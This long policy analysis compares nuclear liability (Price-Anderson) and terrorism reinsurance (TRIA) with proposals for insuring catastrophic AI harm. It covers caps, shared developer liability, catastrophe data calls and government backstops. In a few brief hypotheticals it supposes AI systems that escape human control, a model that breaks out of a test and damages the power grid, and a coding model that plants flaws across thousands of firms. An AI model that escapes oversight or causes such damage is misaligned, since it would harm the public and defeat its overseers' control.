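The Act added $500 million of government money to the $60 million available from private insurers and capped the industry's liability for any one accident at the total, $560 million. Utilities and their suppliers knew the most they could owe, and the public could count on at least some compensation.

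Congress expected the government's share to shrink. From 1965, every extra dollar of private insurance reduced the federal promise by a dollar. In 1975 Congress added a retrospective assessment, which is a charge on every firm in an industry after one of them has an accident. Operators would owe up to $5 million for each large reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the assessments could raise $400 million, and private insurance provided another $160 million. Together they covered the full $560 million liability cap, so the federal share fell to zero. Since then, the cap has risen as the industry's own coverage has grown.

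### The two layers today

The owners of each plant site must buy $500 million of liability insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Reactors at the same site share this coverage. The only seller is the insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

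If claims exceed $500 million, the second layer begins, and the owners of all the large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this comes to about $15 billion. If that runs out, the owners owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent more per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, puts the two layers and the surcharge at about $16.3 billion in total, which is the most the industry owes.

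Reactor owners would pay almost all of the second layer only after an accident, in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The yearly ceiling protects the utilities. Arceneaux and colleagues found that a sample of them could afford $20 million to $50 million per reactor a year, but that above $50 million some smaller companies and some with several reactors might be unable to pay.

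Private insurers have not increased the amount of cover they offer, in real terms, since the Act began. The $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, slightly more than they offer now. All the real growth in cover has come from operators' promises to pay for one another's accidents. If AI insurance followed the same course, private insurers might never supply much more than the bottom layer.

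### Three accidents

Suppose the only reactor at its site releases radiation and does $10 billion of damage to the people and businesses around it. ANI pays the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor over a little more than four years. A company with 20 reactors owes $2 billion, even if it had nothing to do with the accident.

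The table compares this with a much smaller accident and a much larger one, all at today's limits.

| Claims from the public | ANI pays | All reactor owners pay | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million, as at Three Mile Island | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $83.7 billion |

The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share as every other reactor owner. If it owns only that reactor, it pays $100 million toward a $10 billion accident, or 1 percent of the harm, even if it could afford far more. A judgment-proof firm can still lose everything it has. Under Price-Anderson, a solvent operator owes the public less than it would under ordinary law, so the threat of damages gives it less reason to be careful.

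An operator can also lose its own plant in an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, and the cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers spent on the public's claims and the lawsuits. An operator that wants to avoid damage to its plant will take many of the precautions that protect its neighbours.

The first layer worked well at Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and some families later returned what they had not spent. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay for an accident at another owner's plant.

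### What happens above the cap

If damages from a nuclear accident exceed the limit, Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act names no source for the money. The briefing for Congress explains this, but it also describes the NRC as indemnifying reactor owners against awards above the limit, which is confusing because it sounds like a federal promise to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues settle the point, writing that the provision is neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee, and that the federal obligation for large working reactors effectively ended in 1982.

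In 1975 Congress committed to "thoroughly review the particular incident" and do whatever it considered necessary to protect the public. In 1988 it added the aim of full and prompt compensation and a procedure for drawing up a plan. Congress would therefore have to review a $100 billion accident, but victims would have no legal right to the last $83.7 billion.

Congress would probably pay something. Japan's government had to step in after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked several reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion. If operators and their neighbours expect a rescue, they have an informal, unpriced backstop for which the industry pays no premium.

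Plant owners themselves consider accidents that cost more than the cap possible. When they modelled their most extreme accidents for the NRC, the estimated economic cost outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The cap rises if several reactors fail at once. For a disaster involving three reactors, the Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion. Owners would then have to pay nearly $500 million for every large reactor in the country.

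The government still guarantees coverage for smaller nuclear operators. It covers university reactors for claims between $250,000 and about $500 million. It also indemnifies the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department can fine those contractors for breaking safety rules, and staff who knowingly break them can face criminal charges. These penalties have to provide the pressure to operate safely that liability would otherwise provide.

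### One company to sue

Price-Anderson also makes it simpler to decide whom to sue. Suppose a faulty pump contributes to a meltdown. Under ordinary law, victims might sue the plant's operator, the pump's maker, the engineers who specified it and the contractor who installed it, and each would blame the others. Under channelled liability, the operator has the duty to pay. Its insurance covers anyone else who might be legally responsible, so victims can bring their claims against one company in one federal court.

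After a severe release, which the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences. Victims have to prove their injury, its cost and its connection to the radiation, but not that anybody was careless.

Insurers like this arrangement because it prevents one accident from triggering claims on many policies. If the pump maker, the engineers and the contractor each needed $500 million of cover, they would all go to the same small group of insurers. Each insurer would have to keep money in reserve in case it had to pay on every policy at once, leaving less cover for the operator to buy. Insurers worry about the same accumulation of risk when thousands of businesses depend on one AI model.

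The drawback is that the pump maker pays the victims nothing. It may still care about its reputation and its contracts, but under the law it is up to the operator to insist on good pumps. That is reasonable when the operator is an expert buyer with its own engineers on site. Under an AI version of the rule, a developer would be liable for harm that occurs after a hospital or bank connects the developer's model to other software. The developer might know little about how the customer had set up the system, and the customer would have less reason to be careful.

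### Whether nuclear insurers reward care

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs engineers who inspect the plants it covers. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the pool uses these inspections to assess and price risks and to recommend ways of making accidents rarer or less harmful. The inspections supplement those by the NRC and the industry's own inspectors.

Premiums depend on the reactor's type, power, containment, and operating record, and on the people and property nearby. Power and location usually matter most, and an operator can do little about either once it has built the plant. But ANI also uses its inspections to calculate an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge for a badly run site. Trout cites data from John Gudgel's thesis, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), showing that this factor tends to agree with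 the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry's inspectors normally keep private.

This is better evidence of risk-pricing than anything from the cyber insurers, since ANI can evidently tell well-run plants from badly run ones. However, ANI keeps in close touch with the other inspectors, so some of its agreement with them may come from sharing information. The surcharge is also small. Even if it doubled the premium, it would cost a one-reactor site about $1.1 million a year, while a large reactor can bring in several hundred million dollars a year from electricity sales, so the engineers' recommendations probably matter more.

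ANI also rewards safety collectively. It puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years, and then returns part of it based on the whole industry's claims record. In 2018 it returned 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008. This gives operators a small common interest in avoiding claims, but a careless plant also shares in the refund earned by careful ones.

Of the roughly $522 million that insurers had paid out by the end of 2018, about $371 million went on investigating and defending claims. Even a specialised insurer with a monopoly has therefore spent far more on lawyers and investigators than on victims. ANI says that most of the large group lawsuits had no legal basis, which may be right, since courts dismissed many of them.

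The government did worse as an insurer because its fee rewarded no precaution except building a smaller reactor. When the government still covered large reactors, the law set the fee at $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce. The operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of federal cover, regardless of where the reactor was or how well the operator ran it.

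### What the premiums implied about accidents

The best-known evidence that nuclear insurers understood their risk comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study of how utilities might guarantee the money to dismantle old reactors. By Trout's account, the study worked backwards from liability premiums and found that insurers were charging as if a serious accident would happen once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The official estimate, from a 1975 government study, was once in 20,000 reactor-years.

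For a country with 80 reactors, the insurers' figure implied a core-damaging accident about every five years, and the official figure implied one every 250 years. A 1992 study for the NRC looked back at what had happened and found a rate closer to the insurers' figure. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers can price a rare disaster without much data, and better than the government's experts can.

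The longer operating record no longer clearly favours the insurers' figure of one accident in 400 reactor-years. The 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, when American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years, so dividing that total by one accident would have given a figure close to the insurers'. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident like it. At the insurers' rate, there should have been about ten, though better safety after 1979 may explain the difference.

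The price per dollar of cover has also barely moved. In 1981 the industry had just under 80 large reactors, with $160 million of cover at each site, and paid about $27.5 million in liability premiums. That is roughly enough to pay one full claim every 460 reactor-years. Today's premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover is enough for one every 455. An insurer that was tracking the danger closely would probably have changed its rate over four uneventful decades. Refunds have made some of that adjustment, since ANI eventually returned about half of the 1981 premiums and 70 percent of those from 2008. But the rate before refunds looks more like a customary price for a frightening risk than an estimate of how likely a claim is.

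For AI, the more important limit is that ANI's premiums reflect only the risk to the bottom layer, which covers the first $500 million of damage. Three Mile Island damaged a reactor's core and cost the insurers $71 million. Because an insurer in this layer never pays more than $500 million for an accident, it could know exactly how often accidents like that happen without knowing anything about how often one would do $100 billion of damage.

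### The operators' mutual and peer inspections

Operators responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects members' plants and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to insure their own property. The NRC began to require insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion, and only the mutual sells this cover. The mutual has also reinsured part of ANI's liability cover, including about 27 percent of each policy in 2019.

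Members of the mutual have to belong to INPO, so an operator that fell out with the inspectors could put its insurance at risk. Joseph Rees called his history of these reforms *Hostages of Each Other*, which fits companies that share a reputation and would share a $15 billion debt if one of them failed. The assessment gives an operator good reason to worry about the other 94 reactors, though little reason to look after its own plant. Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective, and attributes this to peer pressure, shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of regulatory action.

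It is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety is due to INPO and how much to the NRC. Both changed what they required after 1979, and every American plant was subject to the NRC and to INPO's peer inspections, as well as to ANI. That left no comparison group like the one Boomhower had in Texas, where the insurance law hardly affected the large oil drillers.

INPO depended on the NRC for some of its power, including when INPO helped remove the two executives who had ignored its warnings. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, describes the system as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies. That seems more accurate than calling it private regulation, so the nuclear record is weak evidence for what a mutual of AI developers could do without a licensing agency to support it.

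### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them. Supporters reply that taxpayers have paid almost nothing under the Act for large reactors, and that victims get faster and more certain compensation than they would from ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, because a government can take on an enormous risk for decades without spending any money if no accident happens.

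Economists try to measure the subsidy as the expected loss that falls outside the cap. Their answers differ by a factor of more than 30:

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | For 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, 1990 | About $22 million | About $2.1 billion |
| Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About $2.3 million | About $220 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 | About $57 million |

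These figures are in the dollars of different years, and the law has changed since the first two. Dubin and Rothwell used insurance premiums to estimate how likely accidents of different sizes were, then extended the estimate to accidents that no insurer covered. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got a figure about a tenth as large. The budget office's estimate was smaller still, at less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Horst later aimed to correct the research on these hidden subsidies in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, using a model that included regulators, operators, insurers and consumers.

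The dispute is hard to settle because the size of the subsidy depends on how often very large accidents happen. A $100 billion accident would leave about $84 billion above the cap. The subsidy is then $8.4 million per reactor a year if such an accident happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, but $84,000 if it happens once in a million. Nobody has enough experience of such accidents to choose between those rates, and the right one can't be worked out from the premiums for the first $500 million of cover.

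Without the cap, most operators would go bankrupt before paying the whole $84 billion. A utility with one reactor and $20 billion in assets could lose all $20 billion, compared with about $166 million under the Act. The public would still bear most of the loss from a $100 billion accident, but the utility would have a much stronger reason to prevent it.

### Nuclear law adapted for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal follows the nuclear law closely. It would make developers alone liable for a catastrophe, regardless of fault and up to a cap. This liability would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of a biological or nuclear weapon, or harm to critical infrastructure. A developer would lose most of its defences, though it could still argue that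 a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

Trout expects a government scheme to deal with risks that no insurer can carry. The definition of a qualifying event would need careful drafting. Radiation leaves physical traces that instruments can measure, but after a cyberattack, a developer might spend years denying that its model had played an important part.

In a coalition report published in July 2026, Trout and colleagues propose a system with more layers than the nuclear one. Ordinary insurers would cover the businesses that use AI. For society-wide catastrophes, they suggest some combination of a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. The bonds would bring in investors' money, which the nuclear system does not use.

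In September 2026 CSIS proposed a staged government backstop. The early history of Price-Anderson is encouraging for such a plan, since it shows that a government can withdraw as an industry's own resources grow. The government's share fell automatically under rules Congress had written in advance, so ending it did not require a political fight. But the withdrawal took 25 years and depended on the number of reactors rising to 80, whereas frontier AI may never have more than a handful of developers.

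Friedman's 2025 proposal for shared residual liability adapts the second nuclear layer. If a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other developers would have to pay the excess. Unlike Price-Anderson, the proposal would make the responsible company pay first. Suppose one of five developers has $250 billion and causes $100 billion of harm. Under an equal assessment like the nuclear one, each of the five would pay $20 billion. Under Friedman's rule, the developer at fault would pay the full $100 billion and its rivals nothing, so it would keep its incentive to be careful.

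If the developer at fault had only $20 billion, it would lose everything and the other four would owe $80 billion between them. The rule would give that developer no more reason to fear the accident than before, but each of its rivals could lose $20 billion through somebody else's carelessness. They would therefore want to inspect that developer, press it to improve or support stricter regulation. They might also want to drive it out of business, even if it wasn't dangerous, because any poor competitor would threaten their money.

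If the same company caused a $1 trillion accident, each of the four would owe $245 billion. That is about as much cash as Anthropic has raised, and few other developers could pay it. Shared liability therefore raises the amount available to compensate victims, perhaps into the hundreds of billions, but the amount is still limited.

### How far the comparison holds

The 95 reactors in the nuclear scheme are similar machines in fixed places. All working commercial reactors in the United States are cooled by ordinary water, and they come in two main types, so what inspectors learn at one plant is often useful at the next. Frontier AI developers use broadly similar methods, but they sell different products and replace their models every few months, so an inspector's findings about one model may be out of date within months.

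A reactor accident happens in one place, so insurers can roughly estimate the worst case from the reactor's power and the value of the property around it. A harmful AI system might run on computers in many countries at once, and its victims could be anywhere. The Price-Anderson Act gathers claims from one accident into one federal court, but it could not force victims in India or Brazil to accept a share of an American fund. A treaty supplements national nuclear compensation across borders, but it would add only about $57 million after an American accident.

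Five AI developers cannot spread a loss as thinly as the owners of 95 reactors, so a rival's failure would cost each of them much more. But the richest developers could each afford to pay $3 billion, enough for five of them to match the second nuclear layer, and they could probably support a much larger one.

Collecting the money from AI developers might be harder than collecting it from nuclear utilities. Utilities' customers must buy electricity even if nuclear power's reputation suffers. After an AI catastrophe, governments might halt the whole industry and investors might withdraw, just as the assessments came due. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making developers set money aside in advance, though that would cost developers far more than promising to pay later.

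The biggest difference is that nobody in the United States needs a licence from a body like the NRC to train or release a frontier model. Nuclear insurers and peer inspectors work alongside an agency that can stop a plant from opening or shut it down later. An AI mutual without such an agency would have to rely on its own power to withdraw cover.

The original reason for the cap also largely doesn't apply to AI. Congress wanted to "encourage the development of the atomic energy industry", and companies had made clear they would not build reactors while their liability was unlimited. Frontier AI developers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap. Trout's main argument for capping AI liability is that it keeps premiums affordable and encourages insurers to commit more money. But an ordinary policy limit already protects the insurer, and a legal cap would mostly help developers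 rich enough to pay more than the cap.

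## The terrorism model: government reinsurance under TRIA

Congress wrote the nuclear scheme when there were hardly any reactors to insure, but it acted on terrorism only after an attack had driven insurers out of the market. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) makes the federal government a reinsurer. After a large enough attack, the government repays insurers part of what they have paid their customers.

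### What insurers did after September 11

Ordinary commercial policies used to cover terrorism at no extra charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers far more than any earlier attack. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that cost at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, of which reinsurers repaid about two-thirds. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism.

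The lack of terrorism cover also affected people outside the insurance industry, because lenders are reluctant to finance an office tower without it. White House economists estimated that postponed construction led to the loss of 300,000 jobs in the 14 months before Congress acted, according to RER's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. The estimate is doubtful because RER is a property-industry lobby that wants the programme renewed, and the American economy was weak for other reasons in those months.

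Many insurance policies now cover losses from AI without mentioning them or charging for them, much as they covered terrorism before 2001. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. Unlike with terrorism, insurers have begun to exclude AI before any disaster. A catastrophe might therefore surprise them less than September 11 did, but more of the victims would have no cover.

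### How the Act works

TRIA requires insurers that sell commercial property, liability or workers' compensation cover to also offer terrorism cover, on terms similar to the rest of the policy. The Act doesn't set the price, and customers can decline the offer. It excludes some kinds of insurance, including professional liability, which pays when a firm's expert work harms a client.

After an attack, insurers pay claims as usual. They can recover money from the government as follows:

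1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The secretary can't certify an attack that caused less than $5 million of losses.
2. The industry's insured losses from certified attacks must pass $200 million in a calendar year. This is the programme's trigger.
3. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before in the kinds of insurance the Act covers.
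4. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 percent.
5. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, the Treasury pays nothing more, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible.
6. In later years the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies throughout the country, including those of customers who refused terrorism cover. The Act calls this recoupment.

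The amount of the surcharge depends on the aggregate retention, which for 2026 is $58.7 billion or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller. If insurers have paid less than the aggregate retention, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the difference. It may also recover the rest of its money, but that extra surcharge can't exceed 3 percent of premiums.

Suppose an attack in 2026 wrecks a financial district, and five insurers each owe their customers $7 billion. Each insurer earned $10 billion of eligible premiums in 2025, so its deductible is $2 billion. Each insurer pays the deductible plus a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $3 billion, and the Treasury pays the other $4 billion. Together the insurers pay $15 billion of the $35 billion, and the Treasury pays $20 billion.

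The Treasury must then collect 140 percent of $20 billion, or $28 billion, which is about 9 percent of one year's eligible premiums nationwide. Before interest, the government comes out $8 billion ahead. Larger attacks on the same five insurers would cost taxpayers money:

| Insured losses | Insurers pay | Treasury pays at first | Surcharges it must collect | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
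| $35 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion | $28 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $28 billion | $72 billion | About $43 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | $28 billion | $72 billion | About $43 billion | $50 billion |

The programme can also leave the worst attacks uncovered. Where state law allows, insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which the Congressional Research Service considers the most likely to cause large losses. The Treasury only reimburses insurers, so if private policies exclude an engineered virus, the Treasury pays nothing for the damage. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because states don't let insurers exclude such attacks from it or limit what it pays.

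### A temporary programme with no premium

Congress meant TRIA to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built the capacity to cover terrorism themselves. Congress has since renewed the programme four times, once after letting it lapse for 12 days in January 2015. The current term ends on December 31, 2027.

Both houses have voted to extend TRIA to 2034. The House passed its bill in June 2026 by 373 to 15, and the Senate passed another by unanimous consent on September 28. The bills differ (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), so the houses still had to agree on one version. On December 7 Newsroom America listed a terrorism insurance bill among the House's votes for the next day, so the extension was not yet law.

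The renewals have moved much of the risk back to insurers. The GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that the deductible rose from 7 percent of premiums in 2003 to 20 percent in 2020. But the government still covers part of the risk, which it stopped doing for large nuclear reactors, and after 24 years there is no private replacement.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the Treasury's reinsurance. From 2003 to 2025 they collected about $73.2 billion in premiums for terrorism cover, and the Treasury has never certified an attack. Some of that money was fair payment for the share of the risk that insurers bear themselves, but none of it went to the Treasury for its share.

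Britain charges for its guarantee. After IRA bombings in London in the early 1990s, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism there too, and in 1993 the government and the insurance industry set up a mutual reinsurer called Pool Re. Insurers pay premiums into its claims fund, and Pool Re pays the government for a promise to lend it money if the fund runs out. British policyholders therefore pay for the cover before an attack. Under TRIA, Americans would pay for much of it afterwards through a surcharge. That surcharge can't reward a careful building owner in advance, because the owner would pay it after somebody else's building was attacked.

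### What the programme changed

The share of policies that included terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to about 60 percent in 2006. In 2025 it was 76 percent, excluding workers' compensation and captives. Cover is also cheap, averaging between 2.3 and 2.8 percent of the policy's premium in recent years where insurers charged for it. About 31 percent of policies, measured by premium, included it free.

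The Federal Insurance Office concludes from insurer surveys and industry comments that the programme has largely worked. Its figures cover one national market over time, with no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of TRIA from the effect of years without another attack on the same scale. Aon told the office that the programme had cut the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80 percent, but Aon is a broker that earns money from a busy insurance market.

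Insurers' behaviour when the programme nears expiry is better evidence. A coalition of policyholders reported that, before past deadlines, some insurers added clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if TRIA lapsed. This suggests that those insurers were not willing to carry the risk alone. The GAO also expects that ending the programme could seriously disrupt the market.

Insurers also sell terrorism policies without federal backing, in a smaller market outside the programme. In 2025 they sold 3,865 of these policies for about $212 million. The policies cost an average of $54,731, compared with $45,044 for similar stand-alone policies inside the programme. The lack of federal backing may explain the difference, but the policies outside the programme may also be larger.

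Private capacity has also grown. If an attack hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, their deductibles would now absorb about $65 billion, more than the insured cost of September 11. The Treasury has seen no disruption from the larger private share. Reinsurers also offer more terrorism cover than they did in 2002, though it has grown more slowly than their cover for natural disasters. A government can therefore withdraw some of its support without insurers leaving the market, at least while they have no large attack to pay for.

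Much less is known about precaution. The Act requires the Treasury to report on six subjects, including prices, availability and the effect on workers' compensation, but not on whether insured firms protect their buildings better or worse. Insurers told the GAO that they adjusted their own ways of limiting risk when Congress changed the terms, which suggests that the share of losses they retain affects how they behave. But these are insurers' accounts of their own conduct, and they provide little evidence about what building owners did.

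In 2025, terrorism cover cost about $27 per $1 million of cover when included in a broader policy and $554 when bought alone, as owners of likely targets tend to do. Insurers evidently distinguish a landmark from an ordinary warehouse. They have much less scope to reward good security with discounts, and none where the terrorism cover is free. If a firm pays $1 million for its insurance, about $25,000 of that is for terrorism, so a generous 20 percent discount for better protection would save it $5,000, far less than a guard costs.

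Low prices for terrorism insurance could reflect the federal backstop, the rarity of attacks, or both. Premiums would probably have had little influence on security even without the backstop, so the American record is a poor test of whether federal reinsurance makes people careless.

### Estimating AI losses without insuring them

The easiest part of the programme to copy for AI would be the Treasury's annual "data call", which involves no payments. Since 2016, the Treasury has used it to collect data from insurers, including their estimates of what an imaginary attack would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI catastrophes.

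In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of building affected and the assumptions about the cloud outage. Each insurer works out what it would owe under its policies, including for property damage and disability claims. It also works out whether that total would exceed its deductible and how much of it the government would pay.

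All but the smallest insurers must answer the Treasury's request for data. Carpenter and colleagues put the response rate at 90 percent or more, which is true of larger insurers, but in 2026 the Federal Insurance Office could confirm only about 74 percent among small insurers, measured by premium. An outside firm collects the answers and combines or anonymizes them before giving them to the Treasury. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimated total loss exceeded $240 billion.

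An AI scenario might involve a widely used coding model that plants the same flaw in the software of thousands of companies, and the flaw shuts down hospitals and payment systems for a week. Insurers would have to add up what they might owe under their property, cyber and liability policies. The totals would show how much AI risk they already cover without having priced it, how much of the loss would fall on uninsured victims, and whether many insurers would be in trouble at once. The government would also learn before a disaster if most insurers expected to owe nothing because of their AI exclusions.

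None of this would commit the government to paying a claim. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. They doubt that insurers would organise something as large themselves. In 2023, 57 underwriting firms took part in a comparable exercise at Lloyd's, while more than 700 responded to the Treasury, according to a 2017 estimate.

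The Treasury has already modelled how a failure could spread through shared software, using a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system and its effect on the combined policies of 61 insurers. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Federal Insurance Office could commission AI catastrophe scenarios within the terrorism programme. This would probably be simplest for attacks in which terrorists use AI. Accidents fit the programme less well, and Congress might have to give the Treasury clearer authority to ask about them.

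Insurers could not set premiums from the exercise, because it estimates the size of a loss and not its probability. As with the worst nuclear accidents, the expected loss depends on a frequency that nobody knows. The Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate what it would cost, so they could produce a careful estimate for an absurd scenario. This weakens Carpenter and colleagues' argument that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters.

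Liability losses would also be harder to estimate than the value of wrecked buildings. They depend on whom the courts would blame, so the scenario would have to include legal assumptions for insurers to use. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be worldwide and set off further disasters, and that the programme might have to change a great deal as a result. But they argue that the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would resemble damage that insurers already study. That seems right for many disasters, though less so for an AI system that has escaped human control. Even in that case, a written scenario could help officials find weaknesses to fix, regardless of insurers' loss estimates.

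### Why insuring a developer is different

Terrorism insurance mostly pays for harm that a hostile outsider does to the policyholder's own property and staff, whereas AI liability insurance would pay for harm that the policyholder does to other people. TRIA does include some liability insurance, which might pay if visitors sued a stadium for poor security after an attack, but even then the attacker is the main cause of the harm.

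If cheap cover makes people careless, it could do more harm with AI than with terrorism. The owner of an office tower can install barriers and cameras but has little influence over whether terrorists exist. Some of those precautions may only divert an attacker to the building next door, so they don't always benefit the public. A frontier AI developer decides what to train, how to contain it and when to release it. If the developer takes less care, the danger increases for everyone, and nobody else is as well placed to prevent an accident.

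Governments also have more reason to carry terrorism risk than AI risk. They run the police and intelligence services that try to stop attacks, and they know things about the threat that insurers don't. With AI, the developer usually knows the most. Free federal reinsurance for developers would therefore support the party with the information and power to prevent a catastrophe, whereas TRIA supports insurers of firms that usually have neither.

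The surcharge might also seem less fair after an AI catastrophe. It may seem fair for businesses across the country to share the cost of a terrorist attack, since it is an attack on all of them. But if a developer's carelessness caused $35 billion of insured damage, a copy of TRIA could make dentists, warehouses and farms pay much of the bill.

### Why the trigger has to come first

Under TRIA, the government pays only for certified acts of terrorism. To be certified, an act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions for aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions), and be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. Acts that are part of a war declared by Congress don't count, except for workers' compensation.

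If terrorists used an AI model to black out a city, the attack could qualify for reinsurance under TRIA. If a criminal gang used the same model to shut down hospitals for ransom, the attack probably wouldn't qualify, because the gang would want money rather than a change in policy. An accident in which a model broke out of a test and damaged the power grid almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because nobody would have intended to coerce anyone. TRIA would therefore do little for the accidents that make AI liability a distinct problem, and a scheme for AI would need a definition based on something other than a human attacker's motive.

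Insurers would need that definition before they sold a policy. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover from an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums, under a scheme with TRIA's terms. If a catastrophe uses up the whole policy and the government certifies it, the insurer pays its $200 million deductible plus a fifth of the remaining $1.8 billion, for a total of $560 million. If the government refuses, the insurer owes all $2 billion. An insurer that couldn't predict the decision would have to charge for the larger amount, refuse to sell the policy, or risk a loss it hadn't charged for.

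Settling the definition after a catastrophe would also invite a fight over very large sums. Insurers would want certification, while a government short of money would have reason to refuse it. Even TRIA's fairly clear definition leaves a lot to one official's judgment. The House bill would require the Treasury to announce a certification review within 30 days of starting it and decide within 90, according to NAR (2026), the American estate agents' association.

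The scheme would also have to define a single event. A bomb goes off at one place and time, but a faulty model might cost 10,000 firms $300,000 each over 14 months. Those losses total $3 billion if the fault counts as one event, but if each firm's loss is a separate event, each is far below TRIA's $5 million minimum. TRIA also adds up losses by calendar year, and the losses from a slow failure could be split between two years.

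The hardest choice may be how large a role AI must have played in causing the harm for the scheme to pay. Almost any large cyberattack will soon involve AI, so a scheme that paid whenever AI played a part could become a general guarantee for cyber insurers. But requiring proof that AI was the main cause might leave victims waiting years for a decision. The law could make developers preserve their logs and open them to government investigators within days. It could also let the government advance money to insurers during the investigation, and require them to repay it if investigators found that the event did not qualify.

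## Whether a government backstop weakens insurers' scrutiny

A government backstop pays for some of an insurer's losses, so the insurer has less reason to prevent them. But the backstop may also persuade the insurer to cover losses it would otherwise have refused to cover, giving it a new reason to prevent those losses. The overall effect depends on what the insurer would have done without the backstop.

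### What the insurer stands to lose

Each year, the developer in the earlier three-loss example has a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion accident, a 0.2 percent chance of a $20 billion one and a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion one. With a $2 billion policy limit and no backstop, its insurer expects to pay $24.2 million a year.

Now suppose the government offers to pay 80 percent of the part of any claim above $500 million, free of charge. In a $1 billion accident, the insurer then pays $600 million, the first $500 million plus a fifth of the rest. The table gives the insurer's expected yearly payments under different arrangements, in millions of dollars.

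| Arrangement | $1 billion accident | $20 billion accident | $1 trillion accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer refuses to sell cover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No backstop, $0.3 billion limit | 6 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| No backstop, $2 billion limit | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Backstop above $0.5 billion, $2 billion limit | 12 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 13.7 |
| Backstop above $0.5 billion, $20 billion limit | 12 | 8.8 | 0.44 | 21.2 |
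| Backstop above $2 billion, $20 billion limit | 20 | 11.2 | 0.56 | 31.8 |

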